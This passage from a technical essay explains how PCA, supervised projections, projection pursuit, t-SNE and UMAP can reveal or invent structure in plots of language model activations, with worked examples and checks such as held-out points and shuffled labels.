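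One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to compare each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread over a small d-dimensional region, the number within a radius r of a given point grows as r^d. The chance that the nearest neighbour is closer than a fraction t of the second neighbour's distance is therefore t^d. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first then averages 1/d, so an average of 0.1 suggests ten dimensions. Noise can raise the estimate because, at very small scales, it scatters points in every direction around the manifold.

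A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but can turn through many directions, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee an accurate plot. A plot can also be useful when the intrinsic dimension is high. Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, note that a dataset with an intrinsic dimension of 10 may still show all its clusters in a flat plot. For example, ten tight, equidistant clusters can appear as ten separate blobs. A reader would identify the groups correctly but would be wrong to conclude that neighbouring blobs were more alike than distant ones. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, describe projection error as unavoidable for all but the most trivial datasets, so a plot should be judged by whether the error affects the particular claim it is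 used to support.

### A three-dimensional plot on a flat screen

To draw three components on a page, software must project the points again, along the line of sight. Any two points on the same line of sight then coincide, however far apart they are. Papaphilippou and Hederman (2024), in *Empirical Study on the Use of 3D Scatterplots as 2D Figures*, observe that without depth cues the reader in effect loses one dimension, and that scientific programs differ in how they make this final projection.

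A still image of a three-dimensional PCA plot, drawn without perspective and with all axes on the same scale, is a flat orthogonal projection of the original vectors. No such projection shows more of the variance than a plot of PC1 and PC2, and the still image usually shows less. Suppose the first three components explain 30%, 20% and 10% of the variance. The flat plot shows 50%, while a view from a corner, equally inclined to all three axes, loses the average of the three figures (20%) from their total of 60% and shows only 40%. Perspective adds depth, but it draws distant parts of the cloud smaller, so equal distances look unequal.

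Rotating the plot restores much of the lost information. If a point has horizontal position x and depth z, turning the plot through an angle θ moves it horizontally to x cos θ + z sin θ. For a small turn, the shift is roughly zθ, so points at different depths move at different speeds, and a viewer can judge depth from the motion. Rotation also separates points that hide one another from a given angle, but it doesn't fully solve occlusion. Gunaratne and colleagues use an artificial dataset of five nested spheres. With solid markers, the outer sphere would hide the inner ones from every side, even though all the points are in their correct three-dimensional positions.

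One alternative is a scatterplot matrix, a grid of flat plots that shows each pair of components, such as Ning and colleagues' 15 plots of the first six components. Three components need only three panels, and every coordinate is visible without rotation. However, the reader has to work out how the panels fit together, which can fail even for simple shapes. For example, removing every second corner of a cube leaves four points that form a regular tetrahedron, but both shapes appear in each panel as four dots at the corners of a square. A few seconds of rotation would distinguish them, whereas the panels would need labels or colours that match the dots across plots.

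Three-dimensional plots are uncommon in published research. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) counts two-dimensional plots in 63 of 71 papers, compared with nine three-dimensional plots.

### What readers gain from the third dimension

In 2013, Sedlmair and colleagues compared flat plots, rotatable three-dimensional plots and scatterplot matrices. They reduced 75 datasets with PCA, a variant of PCA that tolerates outliers, multidimensional scaling (which tries to match the original distances), and t-SNE. They drew each of the 272 successful reductions in all three ways, producing 816 displays. Two trained coders each spent about 80 hours rating how clearly every coloured class stood apart from the others, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed well, with a reliability score of 0.858, where 0.8 is usually good enough.

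The flat plot was often sufficient. When it was not, switching to another reduction method helped more than adding a dimension. In an artificial dataset with 15 classes entangled in 15 dimensions, PCA and multidimensional scaling did not reveal the classes, but a flat t-SNE plot separated all 15. A scatterplot matrix occasionally helped, as with a dataset whose groups became visible in PC2 and PC3. Interactive three-dimensional plots rarely helped, even with data designed to favor them. For example, one dataset had three long, thin classes that no flat linear projection could fully separate, but they overlapped only slightly in the flat PCA plot.

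The case against three-dimensional plots is weaker for PCA than this summary suggests. Sedlmair and colleagues compared each three-dimensional plot's rating with the better of the ratings for the flat plot and the matrix. This put three-dimensional plots at a disadvantage, because the better of two noisy scores tends to beat a single one, yet they were significantly worse only for t-SNE. The researchers assumed from earlier work that rotation takes extra time and did not measure it. The first author was one of the coders, and the team expected from the start that three-dimensional plots would rarely help.

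The data and the task also differ from those in language model research. Half the datasets had seven or fewer original dimensions, and none had more than 159. The coders judged only whether known classes were separate. Sedlmair and colleagues acknowledge that interactive plots would probably make an overall shape easier to reconstruct, but consider this unimportant for checking clusters. Reconstructing the shape matters a great deal when researchers claim to have found a helix or a ring.

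Earlier experiments reviewed by Sedlmair and colleagues also mostly favoured flat plots. Newby found that people could navigate a three-dimensional plot but had trouble judging distances and became disoriented. In Westerman and Cribbin's search task, the flat plot was as good or better even when it showed only 50 to 70% of the variance in the three-dimensional one. Since PC3 never has more variance than PC1 or PC2, a flat PCA plot always keeps at least two-thirds of the variance in the three-dimensional version. Going by Westerman and Cribbin's result, a searcher would lose little or nothing by using the flat plot.

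Yang, Tompkin and colleagues ran a newer experiment with neural network representations in *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots*. They asked 32 people to estimate how accurately a network sorted its inputs into classes. Each plot used t-SNE to show the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, coloured by the correct class. The network was a small one that answers questions about text in half of the conditions, and an image classifier in the rest. Participants saw the plots on a monitor and in a virtual reality headset, and could rotate some of the three-dimensional ones.

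Rotation and movement reduced the average error by about 13% (95% credible interval 6 to 19%) but made answers take 80% longer. Going from two dimensions to three appeared to increase the error by 11%, but the interval runs from a 4% decrease to a 28% increase, so the effect may be zero. The third dimension also made answers take 12% longer. If the two effects simply multiply, a rotatable three-dimensional plot gives about the same error as a static two-dimensional one, and answers take about twice as long. Nine participants complained that points hid one another, and twelve found rotation helpful.

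Yang and colleagues note that three-dimensional t-SNE usually matches the original data more closely than the flat version, by the measure t-SNE minimises. Their participants therefore probably had a more accurate picture in three dimensions, but they did not read it more accurately. Participants saw flat plots only as static images, so the experiment did not test whether interaction would also help with those.

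A headset adds real depth perception, but in this experiment it made no clear difference to the error and increased response times by about 45%. The design of the environment may be partly responsible. *Evaluating Immersive Approaches to Multidimensional Information Visualization* (Wagner Filho, Freitas and Nedel) first tested a virtual environment in which people found information with less effort and navigation, but worked slowly and often felt discomfort. The team then replaced artificial flying with a virtual desk, where users reach out and handle the plot. *VirtualDesk* (Wagner Filho and colleagues, 2018) reports equal or better performance on all analytical tasks, with little or no extra time.

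## Which dimensions should be shown?

A plot can show only two or three directions out of thousands, and most researchers choose the first principal components. Those directions may not capture the property of interest. Researchers who know which property they want to show can use labels, such as dates or map coordinates, to find axes that display it. However, with thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred points, the same methods produce an equally good picture from random noise. A picture made with labels is therefore convincing only if the pattern also appears in points that weren't used to choose the axes.

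### A property that the first components miss

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations reflect when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a made-up alias so the model could not rely on what it already knew. The training ran in stages, with different people in each. Afterwards, they asked the model what an alias meant and recorded the activation vector at the prompt's last token in layer 13 of 16.

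In a two-stage run, PCA was fitted to the vectors of the early and late groups together. PC1 explained less than 7% of the variance, PC2 less than 6%, and the first ten components combined less than 30%. The two groups overlapped completely on the plane of PC1 and PC2.

Linear probes could still tell the stages apart. In a separate run with six stages, which gave the best result, a probe distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy on people not included in the probe's training. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate. In that run, the plane that best displays the six stage centroids holds only 1.13% of the variance of the individual vectors. Probes could also tell stages apart in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a lighter form of fine-tuning, where accuracy was about 85%.

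A short formula explains how this can happen. Suppose two equally large groups have means that differ by the vector δ, and W is the covariance matrix within each group. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is

vᵀWv + ¼(v·δ)²

The first term is the spread within the groups, and the second comes from the gap between them. PCA maximises their sum, but how well a direction separates the groups depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread, |v·δ| / √(vᵀWv). A large first term therefore makes PCA more likely to pick a direction, even though it makes that direction worse at separating the groups.

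In this example, two Gaussian groups have means at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and each has a standard deviation of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. The table compares PC1 with two axes computed using the group labels. The last column gives the share of points that fall on their own group's side of the midpoint.

| Axis | Direction | Gap between means | Spread within a group | Correct side |
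|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | (0.998, 0.063) | 2.12 | 3.99 | 60% |
| Difference of means | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.83 | 2.85 | 69% |
| Linear discriminant | (0.016, 1.000) | 2.03 | 0.50 | 98% |

PC1 explains 93% of the variance here and is barely better than a coin toss at separating the groups.

### Later components

One remedy that needs no labels is to plot later components. In one published example, the days of the week form a ring in the second and third components. A grid of every pair of k components has k(k − 1)/2 panels, which is 45 for ten components and 1,225 for fifty.

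Two components with equal eigenvalues belong in the same panel. Any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is an equally valid choice of components, and small changes in the data can rotate one pair into another. Karkada and colleagues show that, in theory, cycles such as the months produce two components with equal variance, and the positions along them are the cosine and sine of the position in the cycle. A panel with only one of these components shows the resulting ring edge-on, so a reader who sees PC1 against PC2 may miss a ring in PC2 and PC3.

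A grid may also contain nothing useful. If the direction that separates early from late training combines small amounts of hundreds of components, no panel will show it. Anyone who looks through 1,225 panels will probably also find an odd shape that arose by chance.

### Using labels to choose an axis

The simplest axis built from labels is the difference of means, the line from one group's centroid to the other's, as in the Assistant Axis. If a and b are the two centroids and m is the midpoint between them, the position of a point x on the axis satisfies

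(x − m)·(a − b) = ½(|x − b|² − |x − a|²)

The axis therefore shows which centroid a point is closer to, and by how much. A third group equally far from both appears at the midpoint.

For the horizontal axis of their main figure, Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the difference between the first and last stages' centroids over two training runs and four prompts. For the vertical axis, they removed the variation along the horizontal axis and took the first principal component of what remained. The six centroids of each run fell in training order, roughly on a straight line.

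Part of this pattern is built in because the axis comes from the first and last stages, but the order of the middle four is not. If the six centroids were all equidistant, the middle four would land on the same point. The plot also includes two runs that weren't used to compute the axis, and their centroids fell in the right order too. The chance of that happening at random is 1 in 720 for each run. An axis computed from only the fifth and sixth stages also put the first four in order, although axes from the first and second, or the second and third, misplaced a few. The straightness is less certain, because the six centroids lay on a slight curve when the team plotted them on their own first two principal components.

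Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes the spread within groups into account. It maximises

vᵀBv / vᵀWv

where B is the covariance matrix of the centroids and W is again the covariance within groups. For two groups the solution is proportional to W⁻¹δ, which gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within a group. The recency data show a similar contrast to the one in the table: the axis of a logistic regression probe, which also takes the spread into account, separated the stages more clearly than the difference of means did. With g groups, LDA gives at most g − 1 directions, so a three-dimensional LDA plot needs at least four groups.

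LDA breaks down when there are more coordinates than points. With 300 vectors in four groups, W has a rank of at most 296, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, thousands of directions have no spread within groups. The ratio can then be infinite, and each group collapses to a single dot. Analysts usually prevent this by adding a constant to the diagonal of W, but the plot's appearance then depends partly on that constant.

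Regression suits properties with numerical values, such as latitude or year. Ridge regression finds weights B and an offset b that minimise

Σ |yᵢ − Bᵀxᵢ − b|² + λ|B|²

where yᵢ holds the known coordinates of point i, |B|² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights. The plot shows the predictions, Bᵀx + b. This map is usually not orthogonal, so the guarantee that distances can shrink but not grow no longer applies. Large weights can enlarge a tiny difference until it spans the page.

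### Maps and belief states

Gurnee and Tegmark produced the best-known pictures of this kind in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical events. Plotting the predicted positions of places gives a map. The probes still worked on a fairly small number of principal components.

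Karkada and colleagues have since decoded such coordinates from simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which are learned only from how often words occur near each other. A map recovered by a probe is therefore weak evidence that a language model has learned anything about geography beyond what these word counts provide. They also derived a bound on the probe's squared error. For large r and evenly spaced points, the bound is proportional to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components given to the probe and D is the number of coordinates to predict. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for years (D = 1) and four times as many for places (D = 2), so three components are unlikely to contain the whole map.

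PCA can reveal some geography without using location labels. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues found that values along the leading components vary slowly across the map, in both language models and word embeddings. Neighbouring states thus tend to have similar values.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map a model's activations to coordinates supplied by theory. They trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can assign a probability to each state and revise these beliefs after every symbol. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the next symbol is one that the first state emits 80% of the time and the other two each emit 10%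 of the time. The probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, before the observer accounts for the process's next move. Beliefs about three states can be plotted as points in a triangle, and for this process the possible beliefs form a fractal. The regression from the residual stream to the beliefs reproduced the fractal.

That shape is very unlikely to be an artifact of the regression, because three symbols can form 59,049 sequences of length ten, far more than the number of coordinates in a small transformer. The 2025 paper on constrained belief updates provides further support. In its experiments, three principal components usually hold most of the variation, and PCA finds them without using the beliefs. For ordinary text, nobody has a comparable list of correct beliefs.

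### Searching without labels

Projection pursuit looks for unusual views automatically. Kruskal proposed the idea around 1970, and Friedman and Tukey developed it in 1974 for exploring data. As *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) describes it, the user picks an index Q that scores every one-dimensional set of positions, and the computer searches for the direction u that maximises Q(uᵀx). If Q is the variance, the result is PC1. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) lists PCA and LDA as special cases.

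Most indexes instead measure how far the positions are from a Gaussian bell curve, because most projections are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions, as Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984). Along a random direction, each point's position is a sum of many small contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. If the vectors have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, their positions behave like independent draws from the same curve. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the theorem for a fixed number of points and dimensions. A bell curve therefore reveals little about a particular dataset, and *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) concludes that the interesting projections are those far from Gaussian. In language models, the first-token vectors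 are much longer than the others, which violates the condition on lengths, so a search that includes them may find little besides those vectors.

One common index is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the positions after scaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 1 for two equal spikes. For two equally large Gaussian groups with the same spread, whose means lie h standard deviations either side of the midpoint, it equals

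3 − 2h⁴ / (1 + h²)²

The kurtosis falls as h grows, so LDA would choose the direction with the lowest kurtosis. In the earlier example, the kurtosis is 2.99 along PC1 and 1.71 along the LDA axis. With enough data, projection pursuit could find that axis without labels.

The grand tour, which Asimov introduced in 1985, leaves the judgement to the viewer by showing an animation in which the viewing plane turns smoothly through the full space. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) writes the frame at time t as Y = XAₜ, where X is the data matrix and the columns of Aₜ are two perpendicular directions. The software picks new directions at random and fills in the frames between them. A guided tour moves towards views with a high projection pursuit index, and a manual tour lets the user turn a chosen variable in or out of view. *dtour* (2026) combines these modes in one program that handles a million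 points, and cites an earlier tool that used grand and manual tours for neural network activations.

A tour can show more than three directions, but a random tour quickly becomes impractical as dimensions are added. The chance that a random plane comes within 45 degrees of a given direction is (1/2)^((d − 2)/2), which is 1 in 16 with ten dimensions and 1 in 17 million with fifty. Users therefore reduce the number of dimensions first. *Casting Multiple Shadows* does this with PCA, so a property that the first components do not capture will not appear in any frame. It also equalises the variance of the components, so its frames have the distortions of whitening.

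### Drawing anything from noise

Suppose we choose any position in a three-dimensional picture for each of n points from a d-dimensional space. A linear map with an offset has d + 1 adjustable numbers per picture axis, one weight for each of the d coordinates plus the offset. Each point imposes one equation per axis. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position (none lies in the flat space through the others), the equations are independent, and some map places every point exactly at its chosen position.

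Three points in two dimensions are enough to demonstrate this. The map 2x − 1.25y − 1 sends A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 0) to 0, 1 and 5 on a line. A and C, the closest pair in the original data, are the farthest apart in the picture.

With 300 prompts in general position at a width of 4,096, each axis has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 300 equations to satisfy. Some linear map will therefore arrange the prompts in any chosen shape, such as a ring or a helix, whatever the text says. Separating two groups perfectly is even easier. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) recall a result from the 1960s which implies that a flat boundary can usually split Gaussian noise with random labels perfectly until there are about twice as many points as coordinates, or roughly 8,192 points at this width.

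An orthogonal projection can't stretch the data, but it can still show noise in an arrangement chosen in advance. Suppose n points are drawn from Gaussian noise in d dimensions, with variance 1 in each coordinate, and each is assigned a position on a line, with mean square s². The shortest weight vector that produces these positions has a squared length of about ns²/(d − n). If this is at most 1, the vector can be lengthened to exactly 1 by adding a component perpendicular to all the points, which gives an orthogonal projection without changing their positions. This is possible when s² ≤ d/n − 1. For 300 points at width 4,096, it allows any one-dimensional arrangement with a spread up to about 3.6 times that of the noise.

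Even the difference of means, which has no weights to tune, separates noise. If the same 300 points are split at random into two groups of 150, the group means typically differ by √(2/150), or about 0.115, in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, this adds up to a distance of 64 × 0.115 = 7.4, while the spread of each group along the axis joining the means is about 1. The plot would show two separate clusters, although new noise points projected onto the same axis would show no gap.

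In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) worked out which shapes projections of Gaussian noise can take as the number of coordinates and the number of points both grow. If the coordinates vastly outnumber the points, some projection of the noise approximates any given distribution. If the two grow in proportion, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible. If the points vastly outnumber the coordinates, every projection looks Gaussian. They warn that with few points and many coordinates, projection pursuit may find apparent structure with no statistical significance, whichever index it uses.

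The theorem is about structureless data, so a projection with clusters exists whether or not types of cell differ in their gene expression. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* nevertheless cites the theorem as a reason to expect that, if the cell types do differ, some projection will reveal the clusters.

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, give limits for curves and surfaces. In an m-dimensional picture of n points of Gaussian noise from d dimensions, the points can't all fall on a smooth s-dimensional shape once n/d exceeds m/(m − s). Counting equations explains the formula, because the m directions have about md adjustable numbers and each point must satisfy m − s equations to lie on the shape, so md must be at least (m − s)n.

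| Shape in a three-dimensional picture | Highest possible n/d for noise | Number of points at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| A few exact spots | 1 | 4,096 |
| Curve | 1.5 | 6,144 |
| Surface | 3 | 12,288 |

Noise may fail to form these shapes well below the limit, and above it noise can still form blurred versions of them. The blur must be considerable when there are many more points than coordinates. Montanari and Zhou measure the root-mean-square distance that the points of a one-dimensional projection must move to form a standard Gaussian. They prove that the maximum for noise is √(d/n), which is a tenth of a standard deviation when there are a hundred times as many points (n) as coordinates (d).

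A distorted projection may exist but be hard to find. Huang and colleagues characterise exactly which one-dimensional distributions a broad class of algorithms, including common gradient-based methods, can find in Gaussian noise. In their view, a projection suggests real structure if its distribution falls outside that set. This standard is sensible, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so limits derived for evenly spread noise are only a rough guide.

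One partial remedy is to search fewer dimensions. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) analyses the effect of first removing directions known to contain only noise. In language models these directions are unknown, so analysts usually keep the first fifty or so principal components instead. With fifty components, each axis has only 51 adjustable numbers, too few to arrange the 300 prompts arbitrarily. However, this step may also remove the direction of a faint property such as training order.

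### Held-out points and random labels

The direct test is to choose the axes with one part of the data and plot the other part, keeping the map fixed, including its offset and any centring. In the noise example, the two clusters merge when held-out points replace the original ones. Karkada and colleagues saw the same problem with real embeddings. When their probe for years had as many components as training examples, its error on those examples was nearly zero, but its error on new years peaked.

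How the data is split also matters. If 300 prompts are ten paraphrases each of 30 sentences, a random split puts near-copies of the same sentence on both sides, so all the paraphrases of a sentence need to stay on one side. For a map, holding out entire countries is a harder test than holding out random cities, which have neighbours in the training set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues split by person, trained the probe on 80% and tested it on 20%, and repeated this for five random splits. They also tried every layer and token position. Anyone who picks the best layer by its held-out accuracy has used those points to make a choice, and needs a third set to measure the final accuracy.

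To test the procedure itself, the analyst can shuffle the labels, repeat every step and compare the result with the original. If the shuffled picture is just as clear, the original is no evidence of structure. A single shuffle gives only an impression, but 99 make a usable test, with a p-value of 0.01 if the real labels score higher than every shuffle. The scores should come from held-out points, because on the training points of a wide model the procedure usually separates both the real and the shuffled labels perfectly.

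The recency probes' accuracy dropped to chance (50%) when Krasheninnikov and colleagues shuffled the labels. It also dropped to chance in two controls for explanations that shuffling can't rule out. One used the model before any fine-tuning, which rules out a pre-existing difference between the two groups of aliases. The other used a model trained on all the data mixed together from the start. Probe directions from independent training runs had cosine similarities well above zero, but these fell to zero when the labels in one run were random.

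### What the two kinds of picture can show

PCA doesn't use labels to choose its axes, though labels may influence which texts or components the researcher shows. If a property is visible when the points are coloured by it, that property accounts for a good part of the variation among the chosen texts. If the colours are mixed, the property may still be present, as it was in the recency study. PCA can also reveal structure that nobody thought to label, which a regression onto known coordinates can't do.

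If the pattern in a supervised plot also appears in held-out points, a linear map can recover the property from the activations. The property may still not be prominent, since the plot's axes may account for 1% of the variance or less. The caption should therefore give that percentage alongside the held-out accuracy.

The label on an axis also doesn't establish what the axis measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained their model on one of the earlier stages, that stage's centroid moved to the "most recent" end, which fits recency better than first exposure. But training one stage for 15 passes through the data instead of five also moved its centroid in that direction. After 30 further passes through all the data mixed together, a probe still distinguished the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy, even though the model had been trained on both equally recently. The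 team balanced the groups on vector length, output confidence and other simple statistics, and none of these fully explained the result. "Training order" describes how they found the axis, but what it represents inside the model is still unclear.

Determining whether the model uses such information requires causal tests. The team showed that the information is accessible by fine-tuning a model further. For aliases outside that fine-tuning, the model identified which of two stages each came from with 79.8% accuracy. They don't claim that models use this information in ordinary use.

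## What do t-SNE and UMAP preserve, and what can they invent?

The linear methods described so far place each point using a fixed weighted sum of its coordinates. t-SNE and UMAP, the best-known neighbour embeddings, instead move the points around in two or three dimensions until near neighbours in the full space are mostly near each other in the plot. The resulting plots have no meaningful axes, but they often reveal groups that PCA would draw on top of one another. The distances between these groups, and the groups' sizes and densities, mean very little, and both methods can break continuous data into separate clusters.

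### How t-SNE places the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It starts by converting the distances from each point i to the others into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i. Points closer to i get a higher probability, and the width σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Each point has its own width, which the software adjusts until the probabilities have the perplexity the user chose. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, and can be read as an effective number of neighbours. If 30 points share the probability equally, the perplexity is 30.

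For a point with only three others around it, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, a width of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.72. Two very different sets of distances lead to the same probabilities:

| Distances to the three other points | Width σ | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 | 1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

In the second row, all the distances are ten times larger, and the width grows to match. The third row adds 100 to every squared distance. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

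The software then combines the two directions into Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, so that all pairs together add up to 1. For points at positions yᵢ in the picture, the matching quantity is

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs. The function 1/(1 + d²) has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly. At a distance of 3 it is 0.1, while the Gaussian exp(−d²/2) is 0.011. In the first row of the table, the nearest point has 55 times the probability of the farthest. If the nearest is 1 away in the picture, the farthest must be 10.4 away to give the same ratio, compared with 3 in the original data.

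This stretching deals with what Van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem, which is that a plane lacks room for many groups at their true distances. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example with ten equidistant clusters in ten dimensions. Arranging them in a plane to match the original distances as closely as possible produced a ring with a radius of 4.40. The clusters had an average diameter of 7.32, so the ring had room for only about four, and the ten clusters overlapped.

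t-SNE measures the mismatch between P and Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

The loss penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing non-neighbours together. A pair with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the loss, while a pair with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.1 subtracts 0.02. Placing non-neighbours together increases the loss only because it leaves less of Q for other pairs.

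To reduce the loss, the software repeatedly moves each point i in the direction

Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ − Qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)

When P is larger than Q, the pair is too far apart and point i moves towards j; otherwise, if Q is larger, it moves away. Most programs begin with early exaggeration, in which they multiply P by a constant to strengthen the attraction and gather neighbours into clumps. Coda and colleagues warn that this phase must end early when the data is weakly clustered, or false clusters form.

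### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) in 2018. It begins by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours, where the user chooses k, and giving each link a weight:

w(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the strongest link always has a weight of 1. The software sets σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k. For three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Distances of 101, 102 and 103 would give the same weights. If the two directions of a link have weights a and b, the final weight is a + b − ab.

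In the picture, the similarity v of two points is again a heavy-tailed function of their distance. UMAP doesn't divide by a total over all pairs. It compares w with v separately for each pair and adds up

w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes apart points with weak links or none. Because there are so many unlinked pairs, the software doesn't compute all the repulsion. Each time it pulls on a link, it pushes one of the linked points away from a few others chosen at random, so the real balance of forces differs from the one in the formula. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) cautions that users should validate any insight from a UMAP plot by experiment.

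In UMAP, the number of neighbours k plays much the same role as perplexity does in t-SNE. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack together in the picture. Lowering it makes every cluster look denser without changing the neighbour graph. The two methods are closely related. Coda and colleagues cite work by Böhm and others in which varying the exaggeration in t-SNE produced a range of pictures that included UMAP's. Weaker attraction gave more separate clusters, and stronger attraction emphasised the connections between them.

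### Distances, sizes and densities

Suppose three large groups, A, B and C, lie in that order along a line, with neighbours inside each group about 1 apart. The gap between A and B is 10, and the gap between B and C is 1,000. With a width σ of about 1, a point in A gives a point in B a weight of about exp(−50), or 2 × 10⁻²², before normalisation. The weight for a point in C is even smaller, but both are effectively zero, so the groups don't attract each other and the weights don't preserve the fact that B is closer to A than C is. The arrangement of the groups in the plot depends on their starting positions and how they repelled each other.

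When the perplexity exceeds the number of points in a group, the groups attract each other, but the gap between them still doesn't reflect the true distance. In a proof, Bergam and colleagues work out an exact case with two equally large groups of identical points. If r is the weight of a point in the other group relative to one in the same group, the loss is zero when the groups are √(1/r − 1) apart in the plot. For two groups of 50, a perplexity of 60 gives a gap of 4.2, and a perplexity of 80 gives 1.8. Moving the original groups a thousand times farther apart doesn't change these gaps, because the widths of t-SNE's Gaussian kernels grow with the distance.

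Group sizes and densities disappear for the same reason. If one group is a copy of another at a hundredth of the scale, and the two are far apart, the widths in the small group are a hundred times smaller and the probabilities are identical. Nothing in t-SNE's objective then makes it draw either group larger. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that density can be lost even when the original data are two-dimensional. Two less common methods, densMAP and UMATO, preserved density better.

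The loss depends only on distances within the picture, so rotating or mirroring the layout does not change it. The loss also has many local minima, and the starting layout influences which one the software reaches. Coda and colleagues point out that with a random start, the relative positions of the clusters are meaningless. Starting from a PCA plot may keep some of the large-scale arrangement. The random seed affects random starting positions and, in UMAP, which points repel each other. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide to analysing single-cell data, notes that each run of UMAP can give a slightly different plot. Fixing the seed makes a picture reproducible but no more accurate, so interpretations should not rely on features that change from seed to seed.

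### How far can t-SNE exaggerate clusters?

Bergam and colleagues prove that a clear gap in a t-SNE plot reveals little about the gap in the data. They measure separation with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups with no separation.

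Their main theorem covers any n points divided into groups of at least two, provided the silhouette score is well defined. For any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is another set of n points whose score is ε times the original, and t-SNE has the same possible final layouts for both sets at every perplexity. The second set may need n − 1 dimensions, so a model's 4,096-dimensional space has room for it when n is at most 4,097.

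The construction uses the cancellation from the table above. It scales the squared distances down, adds the same constant to each, and finds points with the resulting distances. For A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 0), the squared distances are 25, 16 and 73. Dividing them by 73, multiplying by 0.01, adding 1 and taking square roots gives distances of 1.0017, 1.0011 and 1.0050. The new triangle is almost equilateral, but t-SNE treats it exactly like the original. When Bergam and colleagues did the same to a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, the t-SNE plots of the original and altered data were hard to tell apart.

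A second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. For any two layouts it can produce from n points, and any tolerance, there are two datasets, one producing each layout, whose squared distances agree to within that tolerance. The 200 nearly equidistant points described earlier are an example of this instability, and UMAP was just as unstable on them.

These theorems don't show that t-SNE creates groups out of nothing. The impostor dataset keeps the order of all the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, well-separated clusters can also have a tiny silhouette score. For example, if two round Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions have centres 20 standard deviations apart, two points are typically 90.5 standard deviations apart when they are in the same cloud and 92.7 when they are in different clouds, which gives a score of about 0.02. Yet a projection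 onto the line between the centres would separate the clouds completely, so a t-SNE plot with two clear islands would be right. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant added to all squared distances may help filter out high-dimensional noise.

Analysts often reduce the data with PCA before running t-SNE, and the two datasets then no longer give exactly the same result. But Bergam and colleagues still got similar pictures from strongly and weakly separated versions in tests with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions.

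### Missed clusters and hidden outliers

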